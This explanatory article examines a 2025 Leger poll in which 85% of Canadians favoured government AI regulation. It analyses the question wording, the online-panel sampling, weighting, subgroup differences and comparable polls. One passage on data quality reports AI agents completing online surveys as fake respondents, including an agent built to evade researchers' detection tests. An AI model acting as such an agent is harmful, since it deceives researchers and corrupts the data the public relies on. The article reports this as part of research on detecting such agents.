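# The 2025 Leger poll in which 85% of Canadians said governments should regulate AI

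## What did the poll ask, and what did Canadians answer?

In August 2025 the polling firm Leger asked 1,518 Canadian adults whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) tools, which include chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 85% said yes. Leger ran the survey online from 22 to 25 August and published the results on 28 August in *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Canada had no general AI law at the time, and its AI minister had said he would put less emphasis on regulation, which is probably much of why a routine poll made national news.

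The figure was still circulating in 2026, when a reporter cited it in CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), a January story about the federal AI strategy. Leger has since polled Canadians on narrower AI subjects. In May 2026 it asked about barring children under 16 from social media and chatbots, according to Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*, and in July it asked about the data centres that run AI, in Leger's *AI Data Centers* (2026). There appears to be no later Leger figure for the same question.

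### The question and the four answers

The survey's eighth question began "Do you believe AI tools should be regulated by governments" and gave the purpose as "to ensure they are used ethically and safely". Respondents could choose between two strengths of yes, a single no, and "I don't know". The middle column below gives the shares from Leger's full report, and the right-hand column is calculated from them by division.

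| Answer | Share of all 1,518 respondents | Share of those who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, strongly | 57% | 67% |
| Yes, somewhat | 28% | 33% |
| No | 8% | – |
| I don't know | 7% | – |

The 85% is the sum of the first two rows. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 91% said yes, more than ten times as many as said no.

Leger found that 57% of all respondents strongly supported regulation, or about two-thirds of the 85% who said yes. Some news coverage got this wrong. *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say* (Global News, 2025) reported the 57% as a share of the people who wanted regulation. That would put strong supporters at 57% of 85%, or about 48% of Canadians, just short of a majority. The mistake is easy to make because Leger's own summary gives the 57% right after the 85% in the same sentence, as if it were a share of that group.

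The same story says Canadians want "governments at all levels" to act. Leger asked only about "governments", so respondents who wanted only a federal law and those who also wanted provincial laws would both have answered yes.

### Who answered

Leger, a market-research and polling company, picked members at random from LEO, its online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Members could answer in English or French.

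Because Leger picked respondents at random from a panel, Canadians who had never joined the panel had no chance of selection, and nobody knows how likely any given Canadian was to join. Statisticians call this a non-probability sample. Leger therefore cannot give a true margin of error, the range around the real value within which a random sample's result would fall 19 times out of 20. The ±2.52 percentage points it reports is the margin for a random sample of the same size.

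Pollsters can correct a sample for traits they can measure by weighting it. They count some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until the sample matches the population on those traits. In this poll, 297 of the 1,518 respondents were between 18 and 34, which was less than that age group's share of the adult population. Leger weighted them up to 401, so each counted, on average, as about 1.35 people. It weighted the 737 respondents aged 55 and over down to 627, or about 0.85 of a person each. Leger also adjusted for gender, mother tongue, region, education and whether there were children in the household. All the percentages it published are weighted.

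### What "regulate" can cover

Leger's question did not define "regulate", which can cover many kinds of rules. A light rule might require companies to label pictures or articles produced by AI. Social Media Lab's *Two-thirds of Canadians have experimented with generative AI* calls for somewhat stronger rules, which would require organisations to disclose when and how they use generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or sound) and to assess the risks of high-impact uses. Other rules apply to particular users. In *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026) asked the public about safeguards for young people's use of chatbots, including age verification, parental oversight, limits on data collection and restrictions on content. Steve DiPaola, a Simon Fraser University researcher whom Global News interviewed about the poll, had deepfakes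 in mind. These are AI-made imitations of real people, and fraudsters were then using them to put politicians' faces and voices into advertisements for cryptocurrency schemes.

At the strictest, a government can forbid a developer to release a powerful AI model without a licence, much as drug regulators do with a new medicine. Regulations differ enormously in what they cost and whom they bind. A respondent who wanted only labels on AI pictures could honestly answer yes, as could one who wanted licences, and the 85% includes both.

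A few other items in the survey narrow this down somewhat. Leger read respondents a list of statements and asked whether they agreed:

- 80% agreed that there should be penalties when somebody knowingly passes off AI-generated information as fact that a human has checked. 51% agreed strongly, the highest share of strong agreement for any statement on the list.
- 73% agreed with prohibiting AI chatbots on children's games, websites and toys.
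- 83% agreed that companies need to do more to regulate the proper use of AI.

Since 85% supported government rules and 83% supported company self-regulation, most respondents must have supported both, which suggests they did not see the two as rivals. The poll is therefore poor evidence that Canadians prefer government to industry as a regulator, but better evidence that they want more to be done, preferably by both.

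On liability respondents did have to choose. When Leger asked who should be responsible if an AI tool causes harm such as a financial loss or bad medical advice, 57% picked the company that made it, 18% the user and 11% the government, while 15% did not know or would not say. (Leger's summary adds that people who have used AI are likelier to hold the government accountable, at 22%. That is a mistake. In the detailed table, 22% is the share of AI users who blamed *the user*; for the government it is 11%, against 10% among people who had never used AI.)

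### Wanting rules and using the tools

The poll also found widespread worry about AI. Among respondents, 83% had privacy concerns, and the same share feared that society would become too dependent on AI tools. In addition, 78% agreed that the tools threaten human jobs, 78% worried about false information during elections, and 66% found the prospect of having AI in their lives scary.

But many of these people also used AI and liked it. In the poll, 57% of respondents had used an AI tool, most often in their personal lives. Leger's senior vice-president Jennifer McLeod Macey thought the true share might be higher, since people do not always recognise the AI in a thermostat or a voice assistant. Among respondents, 62% said AI content is useful and 60% said the tools improve efficiency. Of those who had used AI, 75% rated the experience good or excellent.

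Leger found that 57% of respondents had used AI and 85% wanted governments to regulate it. Support for regulation was 88% among people who had used AI and 81% among people who never had, so about half of all respondents had both used AI and wanted it regulated.

The same reasoning works for satisfaction, where Leger published no cross-tabulation. Even if all of the 12% of AI users who did not say yes to regulation were happy with the tools, 63% of users would still be happy with AI and want rules for it, so that is the minimum. Someone can hold both views, just as people who drive every day generally want speed limits and brake standards.

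Canadians were much more divided on AI's overall effect than on regulation. When asked about AI tools, 34% called them good for society, 36% called them bad, and 31% did not know or preferred not to answer (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Since only 15% of respondents did not say yes to regulation, at least 19% must have thought AI good for society and still wanted governments to regulate it, which is more than half of those who thought it good.

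Nearly a third of respondents did not say whether AI is good for society, but only 7% were unsure whether governments should regulate it. When Leger asked whether Canada is keeping pace with other countries on AI innovation and regulation, 41% gave no opinion. Many people were therefore sure that there should be rules but had little idea what rules existed, in Canada or anywhere else. That is a reasonable position, but it means the 85% support is better read as a general demand for oversight than as a judgement on the laws of 2025.

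Trust also depended heavily on the task. Among respondents, 64% would trust an AI tool with household tasks such as adjusting the thermostat, 48% with tutoring or other help with education, 36% with health questions, 31% with legal advice, 25% with mental health support, and 18% with teaching their own child in place of a teacher. Someone with this pattern of trust has reason to want strict rules for an AI doctor and hardly any for an AI thermostat, but the regulation question covered "AI tools" as a single category.

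### How the press reported it

The Canadian Press, the national news agency, was the first to report the poll. The short version by Karadeglija (2025), dated 27 August, led with the "overwhelming majority" in favour of regulation and contrasted it with the minister's plan to put less emphasis on regulation. A longer version, published the next day as CFJC Today's *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025), added McLeod Macey's interpretation that "it's very clear Canadians want government involved." Both versions explained why an online survey cannot have a margin of error.

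The agency was less careful about who had answered which question. It opened its longer story by reporting that almost half of Canadians were worried about cognitive decline. Leger put that question only to people who had used AI, and 46% of them were worried that it might make them intellectually lazy or weaken their cognitive skills. That is about 26% of all respondents. The agency also reported that 73% of respondents had tried chatbots, but Leger based that figure only on AI users who rated their experience at least fair. Among all respondents, the share is closer to 41%. The agency also wrote that AI use was up "10 per cent" since March, but it had risen from 47% to 57%, which is 10 percentage points, or an increase of about a fifth. None of this affects the 85% figure, which Leger calculated from the full sample.

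Global News published its story on 28 August and got a more cautious comment from McLeod Macey. She said trust and concern vary with the type of AI, and "It won't be a one-size-fits-all, it's really quite nuanced." Her two remarks are broadly consistent, since respondents overwhelmingly wanted governments to be involved, and she was warning against reading a single policy into that result. The minister's office, replying to the same story, said the government "remains committed" to responsible and safe use of AI, which was compatible with almost any policy.

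Global News also introduced a confusion by suggesting that people wanted regulation for different reasons, citing as evidence the split between those who thought AI was good for society and those who thought it was bad. A week later, Global Government Forum's *Most Canadians want government to regulate AI, poll finds* (2025) took this further and presented the 34% and the 36% as examples of respondents' reasons for supporting regulation. Leger never asked for reasons. It asked everybody a separate question about whether AI was good or bad for society, including the 8% who opposed regulation and the 7% who were unsure about it.

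## How accurate is the 85%, and which groups differ?

Random sampling error on the 85% is about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is that people who join online panels may view AI regulation differently from other Canadians. Nobody can calculate the size of any resulting error from the poll alone, but researchers have compared panels with better data, and an error of the size they usually find would still leave a large majority in favour.

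### What ±2.52 means

The Canadian Research Insights Council (CRIC), which sets standards for the country's pollsters, says pollsters cannot assign a margin of error to an online survey because it does not sample the population at random. Narcity gave this explanation in its story on Leger's May 2026 poll. Pollsters can calculate a margin of error only when they know each person's chance of selection.

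For a simple random sample the calculation is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a margin that holds in 19 samples out of 20. With 1,518 respondents and *p* = 0.5, the formula gives ±2.5 points, the figure Leger gives "for comparison". Pollsters use 0.5 because it produces the widest margin, so one number can cover every question in a survey. But Change Research (2025), an American polling firm, warns in its method notes that this is a poor approximation for shares close to 0 or 1. With *p* = 0.85, the margin shrinks to ±1.8 points. A random sample with Leger's result would put the true figure between about 83% and 87%.

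Some surveys do sample people randomly, which justifies reporting a margin of error. In late 2025, the firm Phoenix SPI dialled random landline and mobile numbers for the federal immigration department (IRCC, 2026) until it had interviewed 2,500 Canadians. It reported a margin of ±1.96 points, which is what the formula gives for a sample of that size.

CRIC lets its members print the comparison figure for online polls, but only with set wording, according to Research Live's *New rules on reporting precision for Canadian researchers*. Other professional bodies are stricter. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) accepts measures of precision for non-probability samples only when the pollster defines them and describes the method in detail (*TI Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). In a conference talk, the pollster Gary Langer quoted older AAPOR guidance that calls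 a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading", and he agreed with it in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026). The European Survey Research Association (ESRA) considers opt-in samples unsuitable for describing a general population's opinion.

Leger followed the Canadian rule and labelled the number correctly.

### What weighting costs, and what it cannot repair

Leger's weighting also makes the results noisier. When a respondent under 35 counts as 1.35 people, an unusual answer from that person counts as 1.35 unusual answers. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision. The usual approximation, by the statistician Leslie Kish, squares the sum of the weights and divides it by the sum of the squared weights. Using the three age groups alone:

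1,518² ÷ (401²/297 + 490²/484 + 627²/737) ≈ 1,467

So the age weights cost Leger about 51 respondents' worth of precision, and the margin on the 85% stays at ±1.8. Leger weighted on five other traits too, so the real effective sample is probably smaller. Even if it were only 1,000, the margin would be ±2.2. (The respondent profile at the back of Leger's report swaps the 627 and the 737 for the oldest group. The detailed tables have them the right way round, since only those add up to 1,518.)

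Weighting by age also hardly changes the result. The average of the age groups' yes rates is 84.6% using the raw number of people in each group and 84.3% using the weighted number. The difference is small because the age groups said yes at similar rates.

Weighting cannot correct for differences that the pollster has no population figures for. Leger can find out how many Canadians are over 55 or speak French at home, but it has no count of how many distrust technology companies or would never fill in an online survey. If panel members differ in such ways from other people of the same age, region and education, weighting leaves the difference in place. The statistics paper *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) makes the general point that correcting this bias requires information about the population from outside the sample.

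Even random recruitment does not fully remove bias from web panels. Statistics Canada built web panels from people who had already taken part in its large random surveys, then compared the panels' weighted results with those of the original surveys. In *A Bias Evaluation for Probabilistic Web Panels at Statistics Canada*, the agency reported more statistically significant differences between the two than it would expect if weighting had removed all the bias.

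### How wrong online panels usually are

Leger's sample would have to overstate support for regulation by 35 points, with the true figure at 50%, for there to be no majority. The LEO panel has a little over 400,000 members, roughly 1% of Canadian adults, so almost all adults are outside it. An error that large would require people outside the panel to be evenly split on regulation while panel members favoured it by 85 to 15.

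LEO is better than the worst panels of its kind. Leger said it had recruited 61% of the panel by random telephone calls over the past decade, in a report for the immigration department on another survey from August 2025 (IRCC, 2025). But people still chose whether to join and whether to answer. In that survey, only 6.22% of the panel members included in the calculation took part. Leger said 20% to 30% was typical and blamed the low rate on a tight schedule, which had led it to send more invitations than usual.

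Researchers can measure a panel's error directly by asking questions whose true answers are known from official data. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (Pew Research Center, 2023) surveyed 29,937 American adults in June and July 2021, using three panels recruited at random and three opt-in sources, with about 5,000 people in each sample. It compared the weighted results with government figures on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work, and found that the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the random panels.

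More recent evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Vehovar and Čehovin (2026), in *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, compared 1,034 survey items in Slovenia with high-quality surveys, most of them official. The median relative bias, which is the error as a share of the benchmark value, was 16% for the opt-in panel and 14% for the randomly recruited one, a much smaller difference than they had expected. Applying the same measure to Pew's American data gave 29% for opt-in samples and 12% for random panels.

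If Leger overstated the true share by the Slovenian median, real support would be about 73%. With the American median, it would be about 66%. For real support to be 50%, the relative bias would have to be 70%. These are medians, so half the items had larger biases, and the median for opt-in samples on American national politics was 83%. That politics figure can't simply be applied to a large majority, because the same error in percentage points is a larger relative bias when the true share is small. A two-point error is 40% of a 5% benchmark but only 4% of a 50% one. The politics figure is still a good reason not to treat 66% as the minimum.

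Even a good panel can also be more accurate in one survey than in another. Rohr, Silber and Felderer tested random and opt-in surveys against population benchmarks in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (2025). They found the opt-in surveys clearly less accurate for single percentages, and weighting improved them only somewhat. Three of the opt-in surveys came from the same panel and still differed noticeably.

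The best evidence Leger has for its accuracy is its election record. Its final poll before the 2021 federal election was within 1.2 points of the official result for every party listed in Leger (2024). That shows the firm can get an accurate national figure from online respondents. Voting is easier to poll, though, because pollsters can tune their methods against decades of election results, while no one has ever counted how many Canadians want AI regulated.

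The immigration department's surveys come closer to a test of opinion because they ask Canadians similar questions by telephone and online. In March 2021, the department asked about a plan to admit 401,000 immigrants. IRCC (2021) reports that 64% of telephone respondents said the number was about right, compared with 46% online, while 21% said it was too many, compared with 36%. The November 2024 survey included Leger's own panel. After hearing that the 2025 target was 395,000, 63% of online respondents said it was too many, according to the department's briefing for its minister, IRCC (2025). Immigration.ca's *How Canadian attitudes changed after immigration levels were reduced* puts the telephone figure at 52%.

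The gaps were 18, 15 and 11 points, but not all of that is panel error. IRCC (2019) attributed part of the difference to social desirability, because people are uncomfortable giving an interviewer an opinion that may sound bad. The online answers may therefore be more honest on such a subject. Even if the full 18-point gap were panel error and the AI poll overstated support for regulation by the same amount, support would be 67%.

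Vehovar and Čehovin found that web panel members were more technologically proficient than respondents to traditional surveys, and that members of the opt-in panel were even more so. Leger may therefore have reached too many AI users, a likely source of bias because they supported regulation more often than non-users. But 81% of people who had never used an AI tool also supported it. If non-users on the panel answer like non-users elsewhere, the figure would fall only from 85% to 81% even if no Canadian had ever used AI tools.

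Most Canadians very likely support government regulation of AI, but the exact figure of 85% is much less certain. The claim that most Canadians "strongly" support it is also less certain than the overall majority. Strong supporters made up 57% of the sample, so a 7-point error would erase that majority, and errors of that size are common.

### Careless, fraudulent and AI-generated answers

The poll's accuracy also depends on respondents being real people who gave their real views. Online surveys pay people, usually very little, and some of them cheat. Langer described an American case in which prosecutors charged eight people in connection with $10 million of fraudulent survey data, some of it produced by recruits posing as genuine respondents. He also said that the British pollster YouGov disowned a 2024 finding that young people were returning to church. The firm had not properly applied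 its anti-fraud checks, and it concluded that fraudulent respondents had moved the key result by "a few points".

An error of a few points cannot create an 85% majority, though it can create a trend in church attendance among the young, where the true share is low. The direction of the error is also uncertain. People who click at random on the four answers to Leger's question will say yes half the time, which lowers the total towards 50%. If a fifth of the sample had answered that way, support among the rest would be about 94%. People who tick yes to everything to finish quickly would push the total up.

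Since 2025 survey researchers have worried more about AI agents, programs that can open a questionnaire and fill it in unaided. The two main attempts to count them disagree:

- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried out 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched in person. They kept the five that worked best. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Most platforms were between 8% and 20%.
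- Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific and his co-authors flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

Prolific paid for the second study and built its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot inspect. The first study used small samples, about 100 people on most platforms, and a human who looked up an answer or pasted in text could also fail. The true rate on an ordinary platform is probably between the two estimates. Both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst, and neither included Leger's panel.

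Much of what researchers call AI contamination is also irrelevant to a multiple-choice question, because respondents don't need a chatbot to click "Yes, somewhat". *Reply to Westwood*, by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), separates people who get a chatbot's help, typically with written answers, from agents that complete whole surveys alone. (Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.) Agents are a more serious threat, but evading detection is expensive. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent whose designer knew all their tests. It was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run for each survey, and the survey paid $1. For now, humans may be a more common source of bad responses. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who traced apparent bots to people abroad with poor English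 who were filling in surveys for money.

If 41% of Leger's sample was fake, as on the worst platform, and every fake respondent said yes, support among the real respondents would still be about 75%. For it to be as low as 50%, 70% of the sample would have to be fake, with all of the fake respondents saying yes. Strong support would fall to 50% if just 14% of the sample was fake and all of those respondents expressed strong support. That share is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found.

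### Which groups differ

Every group in Leger's tables favoured regulation by a wide margin. The last column below gives the margin of error on each group's total yes, calculated as if the group were a random sample.

| Group | Respondents | Total yes | Yes, strongly | No | Don't know | Margin on yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Canada | 101 | 88% | 67% | 9% | 4% | ±6 |
| Quebec | 403 | 89% | 58% | 6% | 5% | ±3 |
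| Ontario | 601 | 85% | 57% | 8% | 7% | ±3 |
| Manitoba and Saskatchewan | 128 | 78% | 49% | 5% | 17% | ±7 |
| Alberta | 128 | 77% | 46% | 12% | 11% | ±7 |
| British Columbia | 157 | 86% | 60% | 7% | 8% | ±5 |
| Men | 740 | 86% | 56% | 9% | 5% | ±3 |
| Women | 778 | 84% | 57% | 6% | 10% | ±3 |
| Aged 18–34 | 297 | 83% | 49% | 11% | 5% | ±4 |
| Aged 35–54 | 484 | 82% | 52% | 9% | 9% | ±3 |
| Aged 55 and over | 737 | 87% | 65% | 5% | 8% | ±2 |
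| Have used AI | 874 | 88% | 54% | 8% | 4% | ±2 |
| Have never used AI | 588 | 81% | 62% | 8% | 11% | ±3 |

Both groups in a comparison carry sampling error, so the margin on a gap is wider than the margin on either figure:

margin on a gap = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For Quebec and Alberta this gives ±8 points, and the gap between them is 12, so it is larger than sampling noise would normally produce. Applied to the other main comparisons, the formula gives:

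| Comparison | Answer | Gap | Margin on the gap | Larger than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec over Alberta | Total yes | 12 | ±8 | Yes |
| 55 and over, over 18–34 | Total yes | 4 | ±5 | No |
| 55 and over, over 18–34 | Yes, strongly | 16 | ±7 | Yes |
| AI users over non-users | Total yes | 7 | ±4 | Yes |
| Non-users over AI users | Yes, strongly | 8 | ±5 | Yes |
| Men over women | Total yes | 2 | ±4 | No |

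These margins are slightly too narrow because they ignore weighting. But if panel members in every group lean the same way, much of that bias cancels out when you compare groups. Rohr and colleagues found that opt-in surveys lost less accuracy on relationships between variables than on single percentages.

The regional result needs some caution because Quebec and Alberta are the highest and lowest of six regions, and with 15 possible pairs, one can show a large gap by chance. In a test that allows for all 15 pairs, a gap must be about 12 points to be statistically significant, and this one is right around that threshold. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

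The two Prairie results also have different causes, with somewhat more opposition in Alberta and mainly more uncertainty in Manitoba and Saskatchewan. In Manitoba and Saskatchewan, 17% did not know and only 5% said no, the lowest share of any region. Among those with an opinion there, 94% said yes, about the same as in Quebec. In Alberta, 12% said no, the highest share in the table, and yes rises to only about 87% when the undecided are excluded.

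Age groups differ mostly in how strongly they support regulation. The share answering "strongly" rises from 49% in the youngest group to 52% in the middle group and 65% in the oldest. Total support differs less, and the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is too small to be statistically clear. Leger's summary describes support as stronger among people aged 55 and over, which is accurate when they are compared with everyone younger, as their total support is about 4.5 points higher, with a margin of ±3.6.

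That age pattern explains most of why AI users said "strongly" less often than non-users, even though they said yes more often. Non-users are much older. About 63% of them are 55 or over, compared with 25% of users. If only age affected strength of feeling, 54% of users and 60% of non-users would have said "strongly". The actual figures are 54% and 62%.

Age cannot explain why a larger share of AI users than non-users said yes overall, because age alone would put non-users slightly ahead. The gap comes from undecided respondents. In both groups 8% said no, but 11% of non-users did not know, compared with 4% of users. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 92% of users and 91% of non-users said yes. People who have tried AI seem more likely to have an opinion about regulation, but their opinions hardly differ from those of non-users.

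Leger published no breakdown by party, so its tables don't show whether Conservative and Liberal voters disagree about regulating AI. They also don't show why support was lower in Alberta. The cause might be the province's politics, its economy or chance, since the sample included only 128 Albertans.

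## Would a different question have given a different number?

A different question would almost certainly have given a different number, and probably a lower one. When pollsters have given Canadians a drawback to weigh or an alternative to choose, the cautious side has led every time, but with roughly half to two-thirds of respondents instead of 85%.

Those polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because their dates, panels and exact subjects also differed. That would take an experiment in which a random half of a sample got the original question and the other half got an altered version. There appears to be no published experiment of that kind on this question, but the many done on other subjects give some idea of how much wording can change a result.

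### A purpose without a price

Leger's question gave ethical and safe use as the purpose of regulation. Hardly anybody opposes that goal, so anyone who said no had to reject it along with regulation. The question was also worded as if regulation would work, so people who want AI to be safe but think government rules would do little to make it so had no comfortable answer.

The question also mentioned no drawbacks of regulation. Rules can delay products, raise prices or send companies to other countries, and respondents clicking through a long survey probably don't think of these things. Mentioning a drawback can greatly reduce support. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When it asked about the same action "even if" American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, only 43% were in favour. Delayed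 software is much less serious than thousands of casualties, so mentioning a drawback would probably reduce support for AI rules by less than 25 points.

Opposition to a law usually forms around its details, and because the question left "regulate" undefined, respondents had none to object to.

### Yes-saying, lopsided answers and question order

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave one random group of Americans the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. Another group got the statement that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. Those figures add up to about 117%, so at least a sixth of the public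 must have been ready to agree with either statement.

Suppose a sixth of Leger's respondents said yes in the same automatic way. The other 68 points of the 85% would then come from the remaining 83% of the sample, so support among people who had considered the question would be about 82%. True support would fall to about two-thirds only if every automatic yes-sayer in fact opposed regulation. The poll also has some evidence against mass yes-saying. Respondents split evenly, 42% to 42%, on whether AI content is accurate, and only 38% agreed that Canada is keeping pace on AI innovation and regulation, so at most 38% can have agreed with everything.

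The answer options were also unbalanced, with two levels of yes and only one no. People take a list of answers as a hint about what is normal. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the options started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up, 38% did. Viewing time is hard to remember, so people probably rely on the list more than they would for an opinion they already hold.

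On AI regulation, this effect is most likely among the 28% who said "Yes, somewhat". The only negative answer was a flat no, so a mild sceptic may have chosen the mild yes instead. If the poll had offered "No, not really" and half of the 28% had chosen it, total support would have been 71%. Half is a generous guess, and the true share is unknown.

Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. 36% said yes when this question came first, and 73% did when it immediately followed one about whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in, presumably because refusing then looked unfair.

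Leger numbered the regulation question 8. Question 7 was the list of 16 statements about AI. Eight were about harms or worries, three proposed that somebody restrain AI, and four were about benefits. If Leger asked its questions in numerical order, respondents had just spent a minute or two thinking about what could go wrong and agreeing that someone should act.

Asking first about penalties and company action most likely raised the share who said yes, but earlier questions can also lower support. Schuman and Presser found that 61% of Americans would allow a legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children when they asked this first. The figure was 48% when they asked it after a question about a likely serious defect in the baby, because the weaker reason looked worse beside the stronger one. Similarly, some people who had just backed penalties and company action could have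 felt less need for government rules.

These distortions also can't simply be added up, because they quite likely affect the same lukewarm respondents. Someone who tends to say yes automatically may also be nudged by a lopsided list and worried by question 7, but can only move from no to yes once.

### When Canadians have to choose

The closest thing to a trade-off version of the question is in the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026), released on 2 June from an online survey of 7–11 May. It asked which of two statements came closer to respondents' own view:

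- Canadian governments "must heavily regulate AI and tech companies, even if it slows development": 68%
- Canadian governments should "leave it to technology companies to self-regulate": 16%

The other 16% were not sure. Among people who picked a side, 81% wanted heavy regulation. In Leger's poll, about 91% of those who gave a definite answer said yes. So even when the question proposed a stricter policy, mentioned a drawback and offered an alternative, people who picked a side still favoured regulation by more than four to one.

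But this test is less demanding than it looks. Canadians who wanted light rules had to choose between heavy ones, no government regulation at all, and "not sure", and many of them presumably chose heavy. The phrase "even if it slows development" would also hardly deter people who want slower development, and plenty of Canadians do. Two weeks after Leger published its poll, Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) reported that 49% wanted to slow AI development and another 13% wanted to abandon it altogether.

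Research Co.'s answer options were also lopsided. The only other choice, apart from "not sure", was to continue "as quickly as possible", which 24% picked. People content with the present speed had no option that matched their view, and some of them are probably in the 49%.

Pollster Alex Kohut of North Poll Strategies offered a fairer choice, giving both sides an appealing purpose, in a November 2025 online survey of 1,687 Canadians reported by CityNews. In that survey, 60% preferred a government that is sceptical of AI and does its best to keep Canadians from being harmed or deceived, while 40% preferred one that supports AI and makes sure the economy benefits. The cautious side's 20-point lead was far smaller than in any poll that set it against self-regulation or all-out speed.

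Kohut also asked what the AI minister should prioritise, and 60% said a law to ensure that new AI technology is used ethically and safely was the top priority or a very high one. That item's purpose and wording are nearly the same as Leger's. Removing regulation so that the Canadian industry can compete with the United States got 24%, even though it also had an attractive purpose attached, which suggests that such a purpose is not enough by itself to win over most people.

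### Pausing, and falling behind

The research firm Public First posed the hardest choices in September 2026, when it polled people in Canada, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, the firm surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country from 13 to 15 September and gave a margin of error of ±2.2 points.

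In one question, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could say that AI is good enough now, so further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for additional benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with Canada in between. Support for continuing was between 31% and 40% in every country. A pause therefore led in Canada by at least five points, probably without reaching a majority.

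The pause option combined two ideas, which may have reduced support for it. Someone who wanted a pause because AI is dangerous, but who thought today's AI was nowhere near good enough, could not endorse the whole statement. In the American part of the survey, 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

Another question included the drawback that opponents of regulation talk about most, losing ground to other countries. Respondents chose between falling behind in AI development for the sake of safety and staying ahead even if that meant taking risks. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept falling behind, according to topontiki.gr's Greek report *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). That is a narrow majority, 32 points below Leger's figure.

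The same survey shows how much a headline figure can depend on which answers are grouped together. Nearly two-thirds of Canadians saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity. Among Americans, The Blaze reports, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those answers total 63%, or 37% without the moderate group.

Timing may also have affected the results. Public First conducted its poll while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news, and after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development. Such news is likely to raise the number of people who want a pause, so the 53% and the poll's other results are a less reliable guide to what Canadians would say in a quieter month.

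### Where the parties part

Whether Canadian parties disagree about AI also depends on the question. topontiki.gr relays Politico's finding that wariness about fast AI development largely crosses party lines in Canada and Europe. The Angus Reid Institute found a wide gap when it asked about heavy regulation, using respondents' votes in the 2025 federal election:

| 2025 vote | Heavily regulate | Leave it to companies | Not sure |
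|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Bloc Québécois | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| Liberal | 84% | 5% | 10% |
| NDP | 86% | 5% | 10% |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because Public First asked how fast AI should develop, while the Angus Reid Institute asked what governments must do about it. Conservative voters may be as nervous about AI as Liberal voters but much less keen for the federal government to deal with it. If so, much of the party gap comes from different views of government rather than of AI.

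Even among Conservatives, 52% supported heavy regulation, 22 points more than supported self-regulation. The margin of error is about four points, so this doesn't establish that a majority of Conservatives support heavy regulation. The party split fits Leger's lower figure in Alberta, where Conservatives are strong, though it doesn't prove that party is the reason.

### Five American polls on one subject

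Several American polls in 2026 asked about the speed of AI in different words, so comparing them is a rough experiment in wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compiles five national polls, by AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, Fox News, and YouGov for both CBS News and *The Economist*. The share giving the cautious answer ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What pollsters asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | Pace about right, or keep it |
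|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep going, or move faster? | 77% | 14% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 21% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% | 27% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly, or about right? | 59% | 33% |
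| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 55% | 37% |

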